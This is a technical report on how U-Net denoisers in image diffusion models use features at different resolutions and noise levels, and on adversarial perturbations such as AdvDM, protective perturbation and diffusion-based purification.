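# How diffusion model denoisers use multi-scale features and what this means for adversarial attacks

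## What are diffusion denoisers, U-Nets and adversarial perturbations?

A diffusion model is a program that makes images out of random noise by removing the noise in many small steps. It uses one neural network, the denoiser (or noise predictor), which takes a noisy image and a number for its noise level and predicts the noise. In many image models the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that processes the image at several sizes and merges the results. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a network fail.

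Adversarial perturbations become relevant to diffusion denoisers when people give a diffusion model existing images to edit, to imitate in style, or to clean up for another system. The effect of a tiny change to such an image depends on how the denoiser treats that change at each spatial scale and noise level.

### Adding noise and predicting it

Much later work builds on the recipe that Ho, Jain and Abbeel set out in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Training begins with a clean image x₀ and spoils it on purpose. The noisy image at timestep t is

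xₜ = αₜ x₀ + σₜ ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each colour value of each pixel, and αₜ and σₜ are the weights of the image and the noise. Ho and colleagues choose the weights so that αₜ² + σₜ² = 1, which stops the overall scale from growing as noise replaces the image. They use 1,000 timesteps and rescale pixel values from the usual 0 to 255 to the range −1 to 1. Under their schedule, αₜ is about 0.95 at timestep 100, 0.28 at timestep 500 and less than 0.01 at timestep 1,000. The result therefore changes from mostly image to mostly noise as the timestep increases. The formula gives the noisy image at any timestep without going through the earlier ones.

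Each training step picks a random image, a random timestep and random noise, mixes them, and compares the network's prediction ε̂(xₜ, t) with the noise that went in. The loss is the squared error, averaged over all three random choices:

L = E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

A strict derivation from probability theory would give each timestep a different weight. Ho and colleagues dropped those weights, which shifts the emphasis of training from nearly clean images to the harder, noisier ones. On CIFAR10, a dataset of 32×32 photographs, this lowered the Fréchet inception distance (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better) from 13.51 to 3.17.

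Once the network has predicted the noise, an estimate of the clean image follows from the mixing formula:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜ ε̂) / αₜ

The predicted noise and the clean estimate carry the same information, but their errors differ in size. An error in the predicted noise is multiplied by σₜ/αₜ in the clean estimate, a factor of about 0.34 at timestep 100 and 3.4 at timestep 500. A claim that a denoiser's output is "sensitive" to something is therefore unclear unless it specifies which output. Ho and colleagues measured the error of the clean estimate on CIFAR10 test images. On the 0 to 255 scale, it was about 38 near timestep 500, 12 near timestep 100, and just under 1 at the lowest timestep.

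To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and works down from timestep 1,000 to timestep 1. At each step the network predicts the noise, and the sampler subtracts a small part of it and adds a little fresh noise:

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − (βₜ/σₜ) ε̂(xₜ, t)) / √(1 − βₜ) + sₜ z

In this update, βₜ is the variance of the noise added at step t of the forward (noising) process, and it rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. The fresh noise is z, and sₜ is its size, which is zero at the last denoising step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent description, in which the sampler repeatedly estimates the clean image and moves to a slightly less noisy image between the current one and that estimate.

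Ho and colleagues saw large-scale features emerge first during sampling and details last. They also tested a model that generates 256×256 portraits by running sampling to a chosen timestep, then continuing from that point several times with different fresh noise. Continuations from timestep 1,000 gave very different faces, while those from later in the run shared pose, hair colour, expression and eyewear. The team concluded that a noisy image at timestep 750 already encodes such attributes, although a viewer cannot see them.

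### What an ideal denoiser returns

A noisy image does not determine the clean one it came from, since many clean images could have produced it. A network that minimises squared error does best by returning the average of all of them, each weighted by how probable it is given the noisy image. Statisticians write this average as E[x₀ | xₜ]. Tweedie's formula connects it to the probability density pₜ of noisy images at timestep t:

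E[x₀ | xₜ] = (xₜ + σₜ² ∇ log pₜ(xₜ)) / αₜ

The score, ∇ log pₜ(xₜ), is the direction in which noisy images become more probable fastest. Adding σₜ² times the score to the noisy image moves it towards more probable ones, and dividing by αₜ then undoes the shrinking to give the average clean image.

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) gives the full proof for the case αₜ = 1. To get the density pₜ(xₜ), multiply the probability of each clean image x₀ by the Gaussian probability that adding noise to it produces xₜ, then sum over all clean images. Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to xₜ multiplies it by (αₜx₀ − xₜ)/σₜ². Dividing by pₜ(xₜ) turns the sum into an average over clean images, weighted by their probability given xₜ. The score therefore equals (αₜE[x₀ | xₜ] − xₜ)/σₜ², and rearranging gives the formula. The same algebra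 shows that the ideal noise prediction is the score times −σₜ, or −σₜ ∇ log pₜ(xₜ).

An average of realistic images need not be realistic. Buchanan and colleagues illustrate this with an "image" that is a single number, either +1 or −1 with equal chance, and αₜ = 1. The ideal estimate is then tanh(xₜ/σₜ²). If the noisy value is 0.5, the estimate is almost exactly +1 with little noise (σₜ = 0.3), but about 0.12 with heavy noise (σₜ = 2), a value that never occurs in the data. Lai and colleagues attribute blur in denoised photographs to the same averaging. The blur is worst at high noise levels. Sampling therefore has to proceed in many small steps rather than a single application of the denoiser.

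Buchanan and colleagues also consider data that follow a Gaussian distribution, a case that shows more directly what a denoiser keeps. The ideal denoiser for such data splits the image into independent patterns and multiplies the strength of each, measured from the mean, by λ/(λ + σₜ²), where λ is the pattern's variance across the data. At σₜ = 1, a pattern with variance 100 keeps 99 per cent of its strength, and a pattern with variance 0.01 keeps 1 per cent. Heavy noise thus leaves only the strongest patterns in the clean estimate, and weaker ones return as the noise falls. Real images are not Gaussian, so this is only a guide to how trained networks behave.

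The same caution applies to Tweedie's formula. Its identity between denoiser and score holds strictly only for the optimal denoiser (*Image Modeling*, 2026), while a trained network approximates the score at every noise level (*Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images*, 2025). Results derived from the formula therefore describe the optimal denoiser, and only measurement can show how closely a particular U-Net matches it.

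### Inside the U-Net

Gallon, Jentzen and von Wurstemberger (2024), in *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence*, describe the U-Net as the most common architecture for the denoiser, though some newer models use a transformer. For example, a U-Net's input might be a noisy image of 64×64 pixels with three colour values per pixel.

The first layers are convolutions, small filters that slide over the image and combine neighbouring values. They turn the three colour channels into, for instance, 64 feature maps, each still 64×64 pixels. All the processing at one size makes up a resolution level. The network then repeatedly halves the height and width and, in the typical design that Gallon and colleagues draw, doubles the number of maps, giving 128 maps of 32×32, then 256 of 16×16, then 512 of 8×8. Each step halves the total number of values, from 262,144 down to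 32,768. This half of the network is the downsampling path. Each position on an 8×8 map corresponds to an 8×8-pixel patch of the input, but it can respond to a much larger region because every convolution also draws on neighbouring positions.

The middle block processes the 8×8 maps, which have the lowest resolution in the network, without changing their size. The upsampling path then enlarges the maps to 16×16, 32×32 and finally 64×64. Its output has three 64×64 channels, which contain a noise prediction for every colour value of every pixel.

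Each stage of the upsampling path receives two sets of features. The backbone features come up from the coarser level below, and the others arrive by skip connection, a direct link from the downsampling path at the same resolution level. The network stacks the two sets, and the next convolution combines information from the different resolutions using weights fixed in training. These weights are the same for every input, but the strength of the features varies with the image and the timestep, so each level's share of the predicted noise can vary too. Skip connections are especially important because the target noise differs from one pixel to the next, and they can carry pixel-exact information without passing it through the 8×8 maps. Gallon and colleagues credit them with better features in the upsampling path and gradients that do not fade during training.

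Convolutions combine only neighbouring positions. To relate distant parts of an image, many U-Nets add attention layers, in which every position takes a weighted average over all positions, with weights that depend on the content. The computation grows with the square of the number of positions. A 16×16 map has 256 positions and 65,536 pairs, whereas a 64×64 map has 4,096 positions and nearly 17 million pairs. Ho and colleagues used attention only at the 16×16 level.

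The network receives the timestep t as a list of sines and cosines of t at different frequencies, which it adds to the features inside every residual block (a group of convolutions that adds its output to its input). The network uses the same parameters for all 1,000 timesteps, and this signal lets every level behave differently at high and low noise.

Ho and colleagues' model for 32×32 images has four resolution levels, from 32 down to 4 pixels a side, and 35.7 million parameters. Their models for 256×256 images have six levels and 114 million parameters. Both kinds have two residual blocks per level. Much of the literature calls the U-Net's downsampling path the "encoder", which can be confused with the image encoder of latent diffusion, a different network.

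### Pixel-space and latent diffusion models

The models of Ho and colleagues work in pixel space: the denoiser sees the pixels themselves. In 2022 Rombach and colleagues proposed the latent diffusion model, which first compresses the image. A separate network, the image encoder, maps an image x to a smaller array of numbers, the latent 𝓔(x). The diffusion model adds noise to the latent and removes it there, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. The mixing formula stays the same with the latent in the place of the image:

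zₜ = αₜ 𝓔(x) + σₜ ε

Training and sampling take less computation on the smaller array. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, call latent diffusion the mainstream choice for AI art applications. An adversarial perturbation of the pixels reaches the denoiser only after the image encoder has transformed it, so damage to the final picture may originate in either network.

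### Adversarial perturbations and how to find them

Researchers first studied adversarial perturbations in image classifiers. Given an image x that a classifier labels correctly, an attacker looks for a change δ that raises the classifier's loss as much as possible within a size limit. The limit commonly applies to each colour value separately. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255 means that no value may move by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps, which is hard to see in most photographs. Small changes to every value add up, however. If every value in a 256×256 colour image moves by the full 8/255, the straight-line distance from the original is the same as if about 64 pixels had flipped from black to white.

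The usual way to find δ is projected gradient ascent, which repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for every colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
2. Move every value by a small fixed amount, such as 1/255, in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Project the result back into the permitted range: any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original returns to that limit, and any that has left the valid pixel range returns to its edge.

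Liang and colleagues use 40 steps of 1/255. Under a limit of 8/255, a value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit after eight steps. The remaining 32 steps correct the values whose best direction changes as the rest of the pattern changes.

A diffusion model has no label to get wrong, so the attacker needs another loss. Liang and colleagues proposed the one that has become the standard starting point, in an algorithm called AdvDM. It takes the training loss and turns it around. The network's parameters stay fixed, and the attacker changes the image so that the noise prediction gets worse, on average over random noise and random timesteps:

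maximise over δ: E ‖ε − ε̂(αₜ(x + δ) + σₜ ε, t)‖², with no entry of δ larger than 8/255 in size

For a latent diffusion model, 𝓔(x + δ) replaces x + δ. The average over timesteps and noise cannot be computed exactly, so each step of the ascent samples one timestep and one noise vector at random and follows the gradient for that sample. Over many steps, the samples approximate the average.

This objective is based on Liang and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example for a diffusion model as a slightly changed image to which the model assigns as low a probability as possible. That probability cannot be computed directly, but the training loss derives from an upper bound on its negative logarithm, and the attack raises this bound. Raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the quantity beneath it, so the argument motivates the objective but does not prove that it lowers the probability.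 Stronger support comes from experiments in which models produce degraded images from perturbed inputs.

A permitted perturbation of 8/255 is about 0.063 on the −1 to 1 scale that Ho and colleagues use. Under their schedule, the random noise that the model adds reaches that size by timestep 16 of 1,000. At timestep 500, the mixing formula has shrunk the perturbation to at most 0.018, while the noise has a size of 0.96. These figures come from arithmetic alone and do not show whether the perturbation still has an effect. Random noise partly cancels when a network averages over many pixels, but an optimised pattern can push in one consistent direction across the whole image.

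Attacks can also target quantities other than noise prediction. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2024) sorts existing attacks into three families. Encoder-based attacks do not use the denoiser and instead push the image's latent towards that of an unrelated target picture. Chain-based attacks run the whole sampling process and push its final picture towards a target, which takes a lot of computation because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. Monte-Carlo-based attacks, such as AdvDM, use the averaged noise-prediction error. This error is an output-level loss, whereas a feature-level loss measures how much the activations inside the network are disturbed. Chen and colleagues also point out that the attacker rarely optimises against the exact process that will later handle the image, since the prompt, the mask and other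 settings are unknown in advance. The perturbation therefore has to transfer from the model used to compute it to that later process.

### Three settings that are easy to confuse

The phrase "adversarial examples and diffusion models" covers three different situations, and the diffusion model plays a different part in each.

A diffusion model can be the target of an attack, in which someone perturbs an image so that the model handles it badly. Often an artist or photographer does this to prevent unauthorised editing or imitation, and the change is then called a protective perturbation. Liang and colleagues test such attacks on three uses of a model. The first is textual inversion, which learns a new pseudo-word from a few example pictures for use in prompts. The second is style transfer, which uses such a word to apply an art style to a different picture. The third is image-to-image synthesis,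 which adds noise to a given image up to some timestep and denoises it from there.

The diffusion model can also defend a classifier that is under attack. In a procedure called purification, the incoming image is cleaned by adding noise and then denoising it before it reaches the classifier. Finally, an attacker can use the diffusion model to generate images that fool a classifier. Liang and colleagues note that earlier research linking adversarial examples with generative models was mostly of this last kind.

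This report covers protective perturbation and purification, but not the use of diffusion models to generate attacks on classifiers. Protective perturbation and purification both depend on whether a small pattern in an image survives added noise and denoising. An artist using protective perturbation wants the pattern to survive the noise and disrupt how the model processes the picture, while a classifier operator using purification wants the noise and the denoiser to erase it.

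## What does each resolution level contribute to the predicted noise?

On average, the low-resolution levels of a U-Net handle an image's broad layout, and the high-resolution levels handle its edges and texture. The balance shifts toward detail during sampling, because a denoiser can estimate layout while the image is still mostly noise but can estimate detail only when little noise remains. Much of this pattern follows from the frequency content of photographs and noise, and would hold for any good denoiser. Experiments that alter features inside trained U-Nets broadly support it, but they also show that skip connections carry more than detail.

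### Signal and noise at each spatial frequency

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern has a spatial frequency f, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the picture. Low frequencies make up large shapes and gradual shading, while high frequencies make up edges and texture. In photographs, the power of these patterns (their variance across many images) falls steeply as frequency rises. The Gaussian noise that a diffusion model adds is white, meaning that it has the same power at every frequency. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, derive a signal-to-noise ratio for each frequency, which in the notation of the mixing formula is

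SNRₜ(f) = αₜ² P(f) / σₜ²

where P(f) is the image power at frequency f.

Suppose that P(f) = 100/f², a rough model of a photograph's power spectrum. The image is stronger than the noise only at frequencies below a cutoff, where αₜ² × 100/f² = σₜ². At αₜ² = 0.9, the noise power σₜ² is 0.1, so f² = 900 and the cutoff is f = 30. The cutoff falls to f = 10 at αₜ² = 0.5 and to about f = 3.3 at αₜ² = 0.1.

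The cutoff is gradual. By Buchanan and colleagues' rule for Gaussian data, the ideal clean estimate recovers a share SNRₜ(f) / (1 + SNRₜ(f)) of the image power at each frequency, which is half at the cutoff. The table applies this formula to the example and lists the timestep at which Ho and colleagues' schedule reaches each value of αₜ².

| αₜ² | Timestep (of 1,000) | Cutoff | Recovered at f = 3 | Recovered at f = 10 | Recovered at f = 30 |
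|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 100 | 30 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.5 | about 260 | 10 | 92% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.1 | about 475 | 3.3 | 55% | 10% | 1% |

These figures describe the clean estimate, and the ideal noise prediction captures the complementary share of the noise power. At αₜ² = 0.9 it captures half of the noise power at f = 30 but only 1 per cent at f = 3, where the strong image makes the noise hard to detect. At αₜ² = 0.1 it captures 99 per cent at f = 30 and 45 per cent at f = 3. Fine patterns therefore appear in the predicted noise at every noise level in the table, while broad ones appear mainly when the noise is heavy. The clean estimate always contains broad patterns but contains fine ones only when the noise is light.

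Fine patterns also make up most of the noise because there are more of them. A 64×64 channel holds 4,096 independent noise values. Averaging every 2×2 block leaves 1,024, so three-quarters of the noise power lies in differences within the blocks, which a 32×32 map cannot show directly. Where the noise is much stronger than the image, however, the ideal prediction is close to xₜ/σₜ, the rescaled noisy input. The finest level may therefore supply most of the predicted noise while doing little more than copying its input. Deciding how much of a broad pattern belongs to the image is harder, and it involves frequencies that the coarser levels can represent.

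These results are derived for an ideal denoiser and Gaussian data, but trained models show the same order. Zheng and Yang (2025), in *Revisiting Diffusion Models*, compared the spectra of a U-Net's outputs at consecutive sampling steps. Early steps strengthened low frequencies, and later steps strengthened progressively higher ones. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026) locates the noise level at which each frequency band of the handwritten digits in MNIST becomes resolved. The bands overlapped when measured separately, because this counted the information shared by coarse and fine bands twice. When the analysis counted only the information each band adds to the coarser ones, the bands resolved in a clear coarse-to-fine sequence.

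Both results concern models that work on pixels. According to *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026), power also falls rapidly with frequency in the latents of modern image and video models, so the argument carries over to latent diffusion. However, *Improving Progressive Generation with Decomposable Flow Matching* (2025) notes that most modern image encoders do not map low, middle and high pixel frequencies to the corresponding latent frequencies, so a fine pattern in the latent need not be fine in the picture. In a latent diffusion model, "coarse" and "fine" therefore refer to the latent.

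### From frequencies to resolution levels

A map of n×n positions can show at most n/2 cycles across, so an 8×8 map can show up to 4 cycles, a 32×32 map up to 16 and a 64×64 map up to 32. In the example above, the recoverable part of the image would fit on an 8×8 map at timestep 475, but would need a 32×32 map at timestep 260 and a 64×64 map at timestep 100. A U-Net can exceed these limits because a coarse level has hundreds of feature maps and can encode fine detail across them.

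Hwang, Park and Jo (2024), in *Resolution Chromatography of Diffusion Models*, worked out the relation between resolution and noise level directly. They shrink the noisy image by averaging each 2×2 block. Neighbouring image values are similar, so averaging leaves the image about as strong as before. The noise values are independent, so averaging halves their standard deviation:

D[xₜ] = αₜ D[x₀] + (σₜ/2) ε_low

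Here D is the averaging step and ε_low is fresh unit noise at the lower resolution. Each halving of the resolution halves the noise and quadruples the signal-to-noise ratio, so m halvings multiply the ratio by 4ᵐ. This matches the 100/f² example, in which halving the frequency quadruples the image power. A coarse version of a very noisy image is therefore fairly clean. At αₜ² = 0.1, a 64×64 image has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.11, but its 8×8 version, after three halvings, has a ratio of about 7, which a full-size image reaches only near timestep 110.

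Hwang and colleagues write τₘ for the timestep at which an image has 4ᵐ times the signal-to-noise ratio that it has at timestep t. They then define the share of new image signal that arrives at the m-th lower resolution as

rₘ(t) = (1/Z) dα²_τₘ/dt

where Z makes the shares add up to one. This quantity, which they call resolution chromatography, depends only on the noise schedule. It does not require running a network. The same reasoning gives a noise predictor that is a sum over resolutions:

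ε̂(xₜ, t) = Σₘ 2⁻ᵐ Uᵐ[ε̂⁽ᵐ⁾(xₜ⁽ᵐ⁾, τₘ)]

Here xₜ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the noisy image after its resolution is halved m times and it is rescaled, and U doubles the size of a map by repeating pixels. Each ε̂⁽ᵐ⁾ predicts only the part of the noise that the next coarser resolution cannot represent. The factor 2⁻ᵐ is there because each averaging step halves the noise.

The sum describes separate networks. The levels of a U-Net exchange features and do not each output a noise prediction, so the formula does not give their actual contributions. It can still be used to combine separate networks into one model. Combining a pretrained 32×32 portrait model with a second network that predicted only the finer noise produced larger portraits. Without the shift from t to τₘ, the combined model failed to remove the noise. Without the rescaling, it removed the noise, but the portraits were less varied and less faithful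 to the dataset.

Hwang and colleagues tested the predicted shares on a pixel-space text-to-image model at 64×64. They measured the guidance term rather than the full predicted noise. This term is the difference between the noise predictions with and without the text prompt, and they split it into resolutions by repeated averaging and enlarging. Subtracting one prediction from the other cancels much of what they have in common, including noise copied from the input, and leaves the prompt's influence. Coarse resolutions dominated the term early in sampling and fine ones late. This generally agrees with the theory but differs in detail. Hwang and colleagues call the test indirect and say that a direct measurement method is still missing.

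A trained U-Net downsamples its feature maps with learned convolutions rather than plain averaging. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* that such a convolution multiplies the standard deviation of independent noise by the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For 2×2 averaging this factor is one half, as in Hwang and colleagues' derivation. In the two downsampling layers of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a large latent text-to-image model, the average factors are 0.20 and 0.15. The noise therefore shrinks, but the image doesn't necessarily stand out more clearly, because small weights shrink the image features too. The proof also assumes independent noise at every position, which no longer holds once earlier convolutions have mixed neighbouring values.

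### What the features contain

Zheng and Yang also compared what enters and leaves each block of a U-Net. For every frequency they computed

log(|FFT(output)| + 1) − log(|FFT(input)| + 1)

where FFT is the Fourier transform. A positive value means that the block strengthened that frequency. Deep blocks changed only low frequencies. That is partly a matter of geometry, since their small maps have no high frequencies to change. The shallow blocks are more informative, because their maps cover the whole range at every timestep. The high-frequency part of their change grew as sampling proceeded, as the signal-to-noise argument would suggest. The authors describe this analysis as preliminary.

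*FreeU* (Si, Huang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier compared the spectra of the skip-connection features and the backbone features that meet in the upsampling path. The skip features contained far more high-frequency power than the backbone features. This finding underlies the common view that skip connections carry detail and the backbone carries structure.

Such measurements are correlational. They show what a feature contains, but a later convolution may give that content little weight or cancel it out by combining it with other features. The size of a feature can mislead in the same way. Every skip feature, and everything that reaches the middle block, comes from the downsampling path, yet an earlier study of U-Nets, described by Lim and colleagues, compared the norms of feature maps and argued that this path matters less than the upsampling path. Finding out what a feature does requires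 changing it and observing the result.

### What happens when the features change

Si and colleagues made such a change in a trained model. Just before the network stacks the two sets of features, they multiplied the backbone features by b and the skip features by s, then compared the generated images. Raising b reduced the images' high-frequency content, and Si and colleagues judged that it improved the images. Changing s had a "negligible influence".

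Their final method, FreeU, is gentler. It amplifies only half of the backbone channels, because amplifying all of them smoothed textures too much, and it amplifies them most strongly where the average activation is high. It also weakens the low frequencies of the skip features. In a study with 35 participants, FreeU's images received most of the votes when compared with the unmodified model's. But when Lim and colleagues later applied FreeU to SDXL with its recommended settings, the Fréchet inception distance over 5,000 images worsened from 18.86 to 31.22, and they found the images oversaturated. The FreeU experiments therefore show that backbone features strongly affect smoothness, but not that amplifying them makes images more realistic.

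Skip connections seem to supply detail late in sampling, despite the weak effect of s. Lim and colleagues repeated the scaling in different phases of sampling, which runs from T, the noisiest point, to 0. Amplifying skip features after 0.6T sharpened edges and added detail. Amplifying backbone features smoothed textures and changed brightness and tone. Scaling either set early, between T and 0.6T or between 0.8T and 0.4T, mostly changed what the image depicted.

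Timing could plausibly reconcile the two results. Early in sampling, the fine patterns in the input are almost entirely noise, so amplifying the features that carry them cannot bring out image detail. Later the input does contain such detail, and amplifying those features makes it more visible. Si and colleagues did not separate the phases, so they could easily have missed a late gain in sharpness among the other changes. This explanation fits the signal-to-noise argument but is still an inference, because both teams judged the effect of skip scaling by looking at images. The phase experiment also does not cover the finest level, because Lim and colleagues left the shallowest skip connections unscaled as "too sensitive". That sensitivity suggests these connections may have the largest effect of all.

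Replacing features tests their role more directly than scaling them. Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, generated two images with Stable Diffusion from the same starting noise but different prompts. While generating the second image, they replaced some of its skip features with those stored from the first. The outcome depended on the resolution level:

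- Skip features from the level nearest the middle block had little effect.
- Features from the next level, where the maps are 16×16, transferred the spatial layout. With an elephant as the first image and a zebra as the second, the result had the elephant's outline and surroundings but the zebra's stripes and colours.
- One level further out, the replacement produced random distortions.
- At the finest level, the result resembled a blend of the raw pixels of the two images.

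Skip connections therefore carry layout as well as detail. The spectra that Si and colleagues measured are compatible with this, since "high frequency" there describes the skip features relative to the backbone features they join. A 16×16 map shows at most 8 cycles across, which is still coarse for the whole picture. Replacements during the first half of sampling determined the main subject, and those during the second half determined the background. The first 150 of 1,000 timesteps had little effect, and the last 150 only refined the image.

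Schaerf and colleagues found that replacing the output of the middle block made almost no visible difference to the image. Lim and colleagues found something similar in SDXL when they shrank randomly chosen middle-block features during the early phase. Shrinking 10 per cent of them raised the Fréchet inception distance only from 18.86 to 18.92, and shrinking half raised it to 20.59. This is surprising if the coarsest level determines the layout. Perhaps the skip connections just above the middle block provide much of the same coarse information, so the network can manage with only one of the two sources. Neither group removed both at once to test this. Schaerf and colleagues note that their result conflicts with research on other diffusion models, in which changes to the middle block alter what an image shows, so the finding may be specific to text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion.

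Nearly all of these experiments intervene over many steps and measure the effect on the finished image. A small change in the predicted noise at an early step can grow over later steps, so a large effect on the image does not imply a large contribution to any single noise prediction. Amplifying or transplanting features also creates combinations that did not occur in training, which may cause some of the damage.

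### Is the coarse-to-fine order necessary?

The order could come from the noise or from the U-Net, whose levels are arranged from coarse to fine. To find out which, Falck and colleagues changed the noise but kept a standard U-Net. Their process, EqualSNR, gives the noise the same spectrum as the images, with strong low frequencies and weak high ones, so all frequencies have the same signal-to-noise ratio at any given timestep. Networks trained with this noise to predict the clean image learned to generate all frequencies together. The usual order therefore comes from adding white noise to images whose power falls with frequency, not from the architecture.

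Image quality did not consistently depend on the order. The team compared the two kinds of noise on three datasets, under two schedules matched for average signal-to-noise ratio. The table gives the Fréchet inception distances with 1,000 sampling steps.

| Dataset | First schedule: white noise | First schedule: EqualSNR | Second schedule: white noise | Second schedule: EqualSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
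| CIFAR10 (32×32) | 17.70 | 15.73 | 13.85 | 13.63 |
| CelebA (64×64) | 8.62 | 8.56 | 6.59 | 10.37 |
| LSUN Church (128×128) | 23.22 | 19.80 | 20.09 | 24.05 |

Falck and colleagues describe EqualSNR and the white-noise model as on a par, but EqualSNR was clearly better at fine detail. A simple classifier given only two summary numbers for the highest frequencies distinguished real images from the white-noise model's images with 62 to 65 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was about 52 per cent for EqualSNR's images, which is close to guessing.

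The paper attributes the weakness of white noise to the sampler's assumption that the outcome of each denoising step is Gaussian. This is accurate only if each step adds little noise compared with the signal. High frequencies have so little power that white noise overwhelms them within a few steps. On CIFAR10, the mismatch with a Gaussian at the first timestep, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.018 for a high frequency and 0.0003 for a low one. Standard diffusion models therefore reproduce the finest patterns least accurately.

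Treating frequencies equally works, but Falck and colleagues could not get the reverse order to work in numerous experiments. That process destroys low frequencies first, so the model has to generate detail before layout. They cannot rule out that some network could learn it. Their largest images were 128×128 pixels, so it is unknown whether EqualSNR would perform as well as white noise at the sizes that current image generators produce.

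## How does the weighting of features change from image to image?

The roles described so far are averages over many images. Even at a fixed noise level, a U-Net activates different features for different images. The most likely mechanism is gating, in which features from coarser levels determine which detailed features from the skip connections continue towards the output. Researchers have measured the differences in activity but have only inferred the gating. No published study appears to have measured how much of the predicted noise each resolution level supplies for an individual image.

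### Measuring how many channels are active

The most direct evidence comes from *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser* (Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli, 2025). The paper trains a U-Net on 64×64 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million pictures, and examines its channels (feature maps). The network is small, with 13 million parameters, three downsampling blocks, a middle block with 512 channels, three upsampling blocks and no attention layers. It is a blind denoiser, which means it receives no timestep and estimates the noise level from the image. Any change in its behaviour therefore comes from the input alone, whereas a standard U-Net also responds to the timestep.

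For each channel, the team averaged the activation over all positions. The network's activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so the average is positive if the channel's feature occurs anywhere in the picture and zero if it occurs nowhere. Each block then has one list of averages a₁, …, a_d per image, where d is the number of channels. The participation ratio measures how evenly the activity spreads over that list:

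PR(a) = (Σ aᵢ)² / (d Σ aᵢ²)

The ratio equals 1 when all d channels are equally active and 1/d when only one is active. For example, the sparse list (9, 1, 0, 0) and the dense list (3, 2, 3, 2) both add up to 10, but their ratios are 100/(4 × 82) = 0.30 and 100/(4 × 26) = 0.96. Multiplying the ratio by d gives the effective number of active channels, about 1.2 for the sparse list and 3.8 for the dense one.

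In the trained U-Net, the ratio rose from the input to the output of the downsampling blocks, so activity became denser. It fell in the middle block and the upsampling blocks. At the output of the middle block it was roughly 0.2 to 0.3, equivalent to about 100 to 150 of the 512 channels.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues interpret this by analogy with older denoising methods, which transform an image so that a few coefficients hold its content while the noise spreads over all of them. Setting the weak coefficients to zero then removes mostly noise. In their interpretation, the downsampling path separates image from noise, and noise removal begins in the middle block. The participation ratio supports this only indirectly, because it shows that channels become inactive but not that they had been carrying noise.

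### Common and specialised channels

Which 100 to 150 channels are active varies from image to image. The team computed a participation ratio for each middle-block channel across about 50,000 validation images and found two groups: common channels, which respond to most images, and specialised channels, which respond to only a few. The images that most strongly activated four of the specialised channels showed, respectively, regular lattices, birds on branches, cylindrical objects and dog faces. One photograph that contained people, repeating texture and left-right symmetry activated separate channels for each.

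Common channels have larger average activations and respond to a wider range of frequencies and orientations. Kadkhodaie and colleagues suggest that these channels represent shared properties such as brightness and the overall structure of a scene. Two images at the same noise level therefore share many active channels but differ in the specialised ones.

The choice of channels depends much less on the amount of noise. The team used cosine similarity, which ignores overall size, to compare each block's list of averages at a noise level of σ = 0.5 with its lists at other levels. The middle block was the most stable, and more noise mostly raised its activity without changing the relative strengths of its channels. This holds over a broad range of noise levels but not near zero noise, where the activity collapses. The comparison also averages over many noise samples for each image, so the response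 to a single noisy image is less stable than these similarities suggest.

The middle-block activity seems to influence the output. In one experiment, the team adjusted a pure-noise input until its middle-block averages matched those of a chosen photograph, then applied the denoiser once. Large structures from the photograph appeared in the result, which looked very different from the output for the unadjusted noise. However, adjusting the input also changes the skip features, which Schaerf and colleagues found can transfer layout in Stable Diffusion. The effect may therefore not come from the middle block alone.

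### How coarse features can gate fine ones

Kadkhodaie and colleagues propose that the upsampling blocks repeat the selection that begins in the middle block:

1. The downsampling path extracts features at each resolution level, and these still contain noise.
2. The middle block suppresses the channels that carry mainly noise.
3. The first upsampling block receives the cleaned features from below and the noisy skip features from its own resolution level. It keeps or suppresses the skip features depending on the cleaned ones.
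4. The result becomes the cleaned input for the next, finer level.

The convolution weights are the same for every image, so the selection must come from the activation function. Suppose a unit in an upsampling block computes ReLU(s + 2b − 3), where s is the strength of a fine edge in the skip features, and b is 1 if the backbone features contain a contour at that place and 0 otherwise. When s = 2, the output is 1 if there is a contour and 0 if there isn't. Raising s to 2.1 changes the output only if there is a contour. In this example, the coarse feature determines whether the fine one affects the output.

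Wavelet thresholding, an older method, already adapts to the image in a simpler way. A wavelet is a short wave pattern with a particular position, size and orientation, and its coefficient measures how strongly that pattern is present in the image. Suppose the noise in each coefficient has a standard deviation of 1 and the method sets every coefficient below 3 to zero. If one image has an edge with a coefficient of 8 and another has a smooth area with a coefficient of 0.7 at the same place, the method keeps only the first coefficient. A Wiener filter, the ideal denoiser for Gaussian data, would keep the same fraction of the coefficient in both images, because that fraction depends only on the noise level and the variance across the dataset.

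Simple thresholding handles each coefficient separately, so it would delete a weak edge with a coefficient of 2 even if the edge was part of a long contour. A U-Net could keep the edge because its coarser features cover a larger area and can detect the contour.

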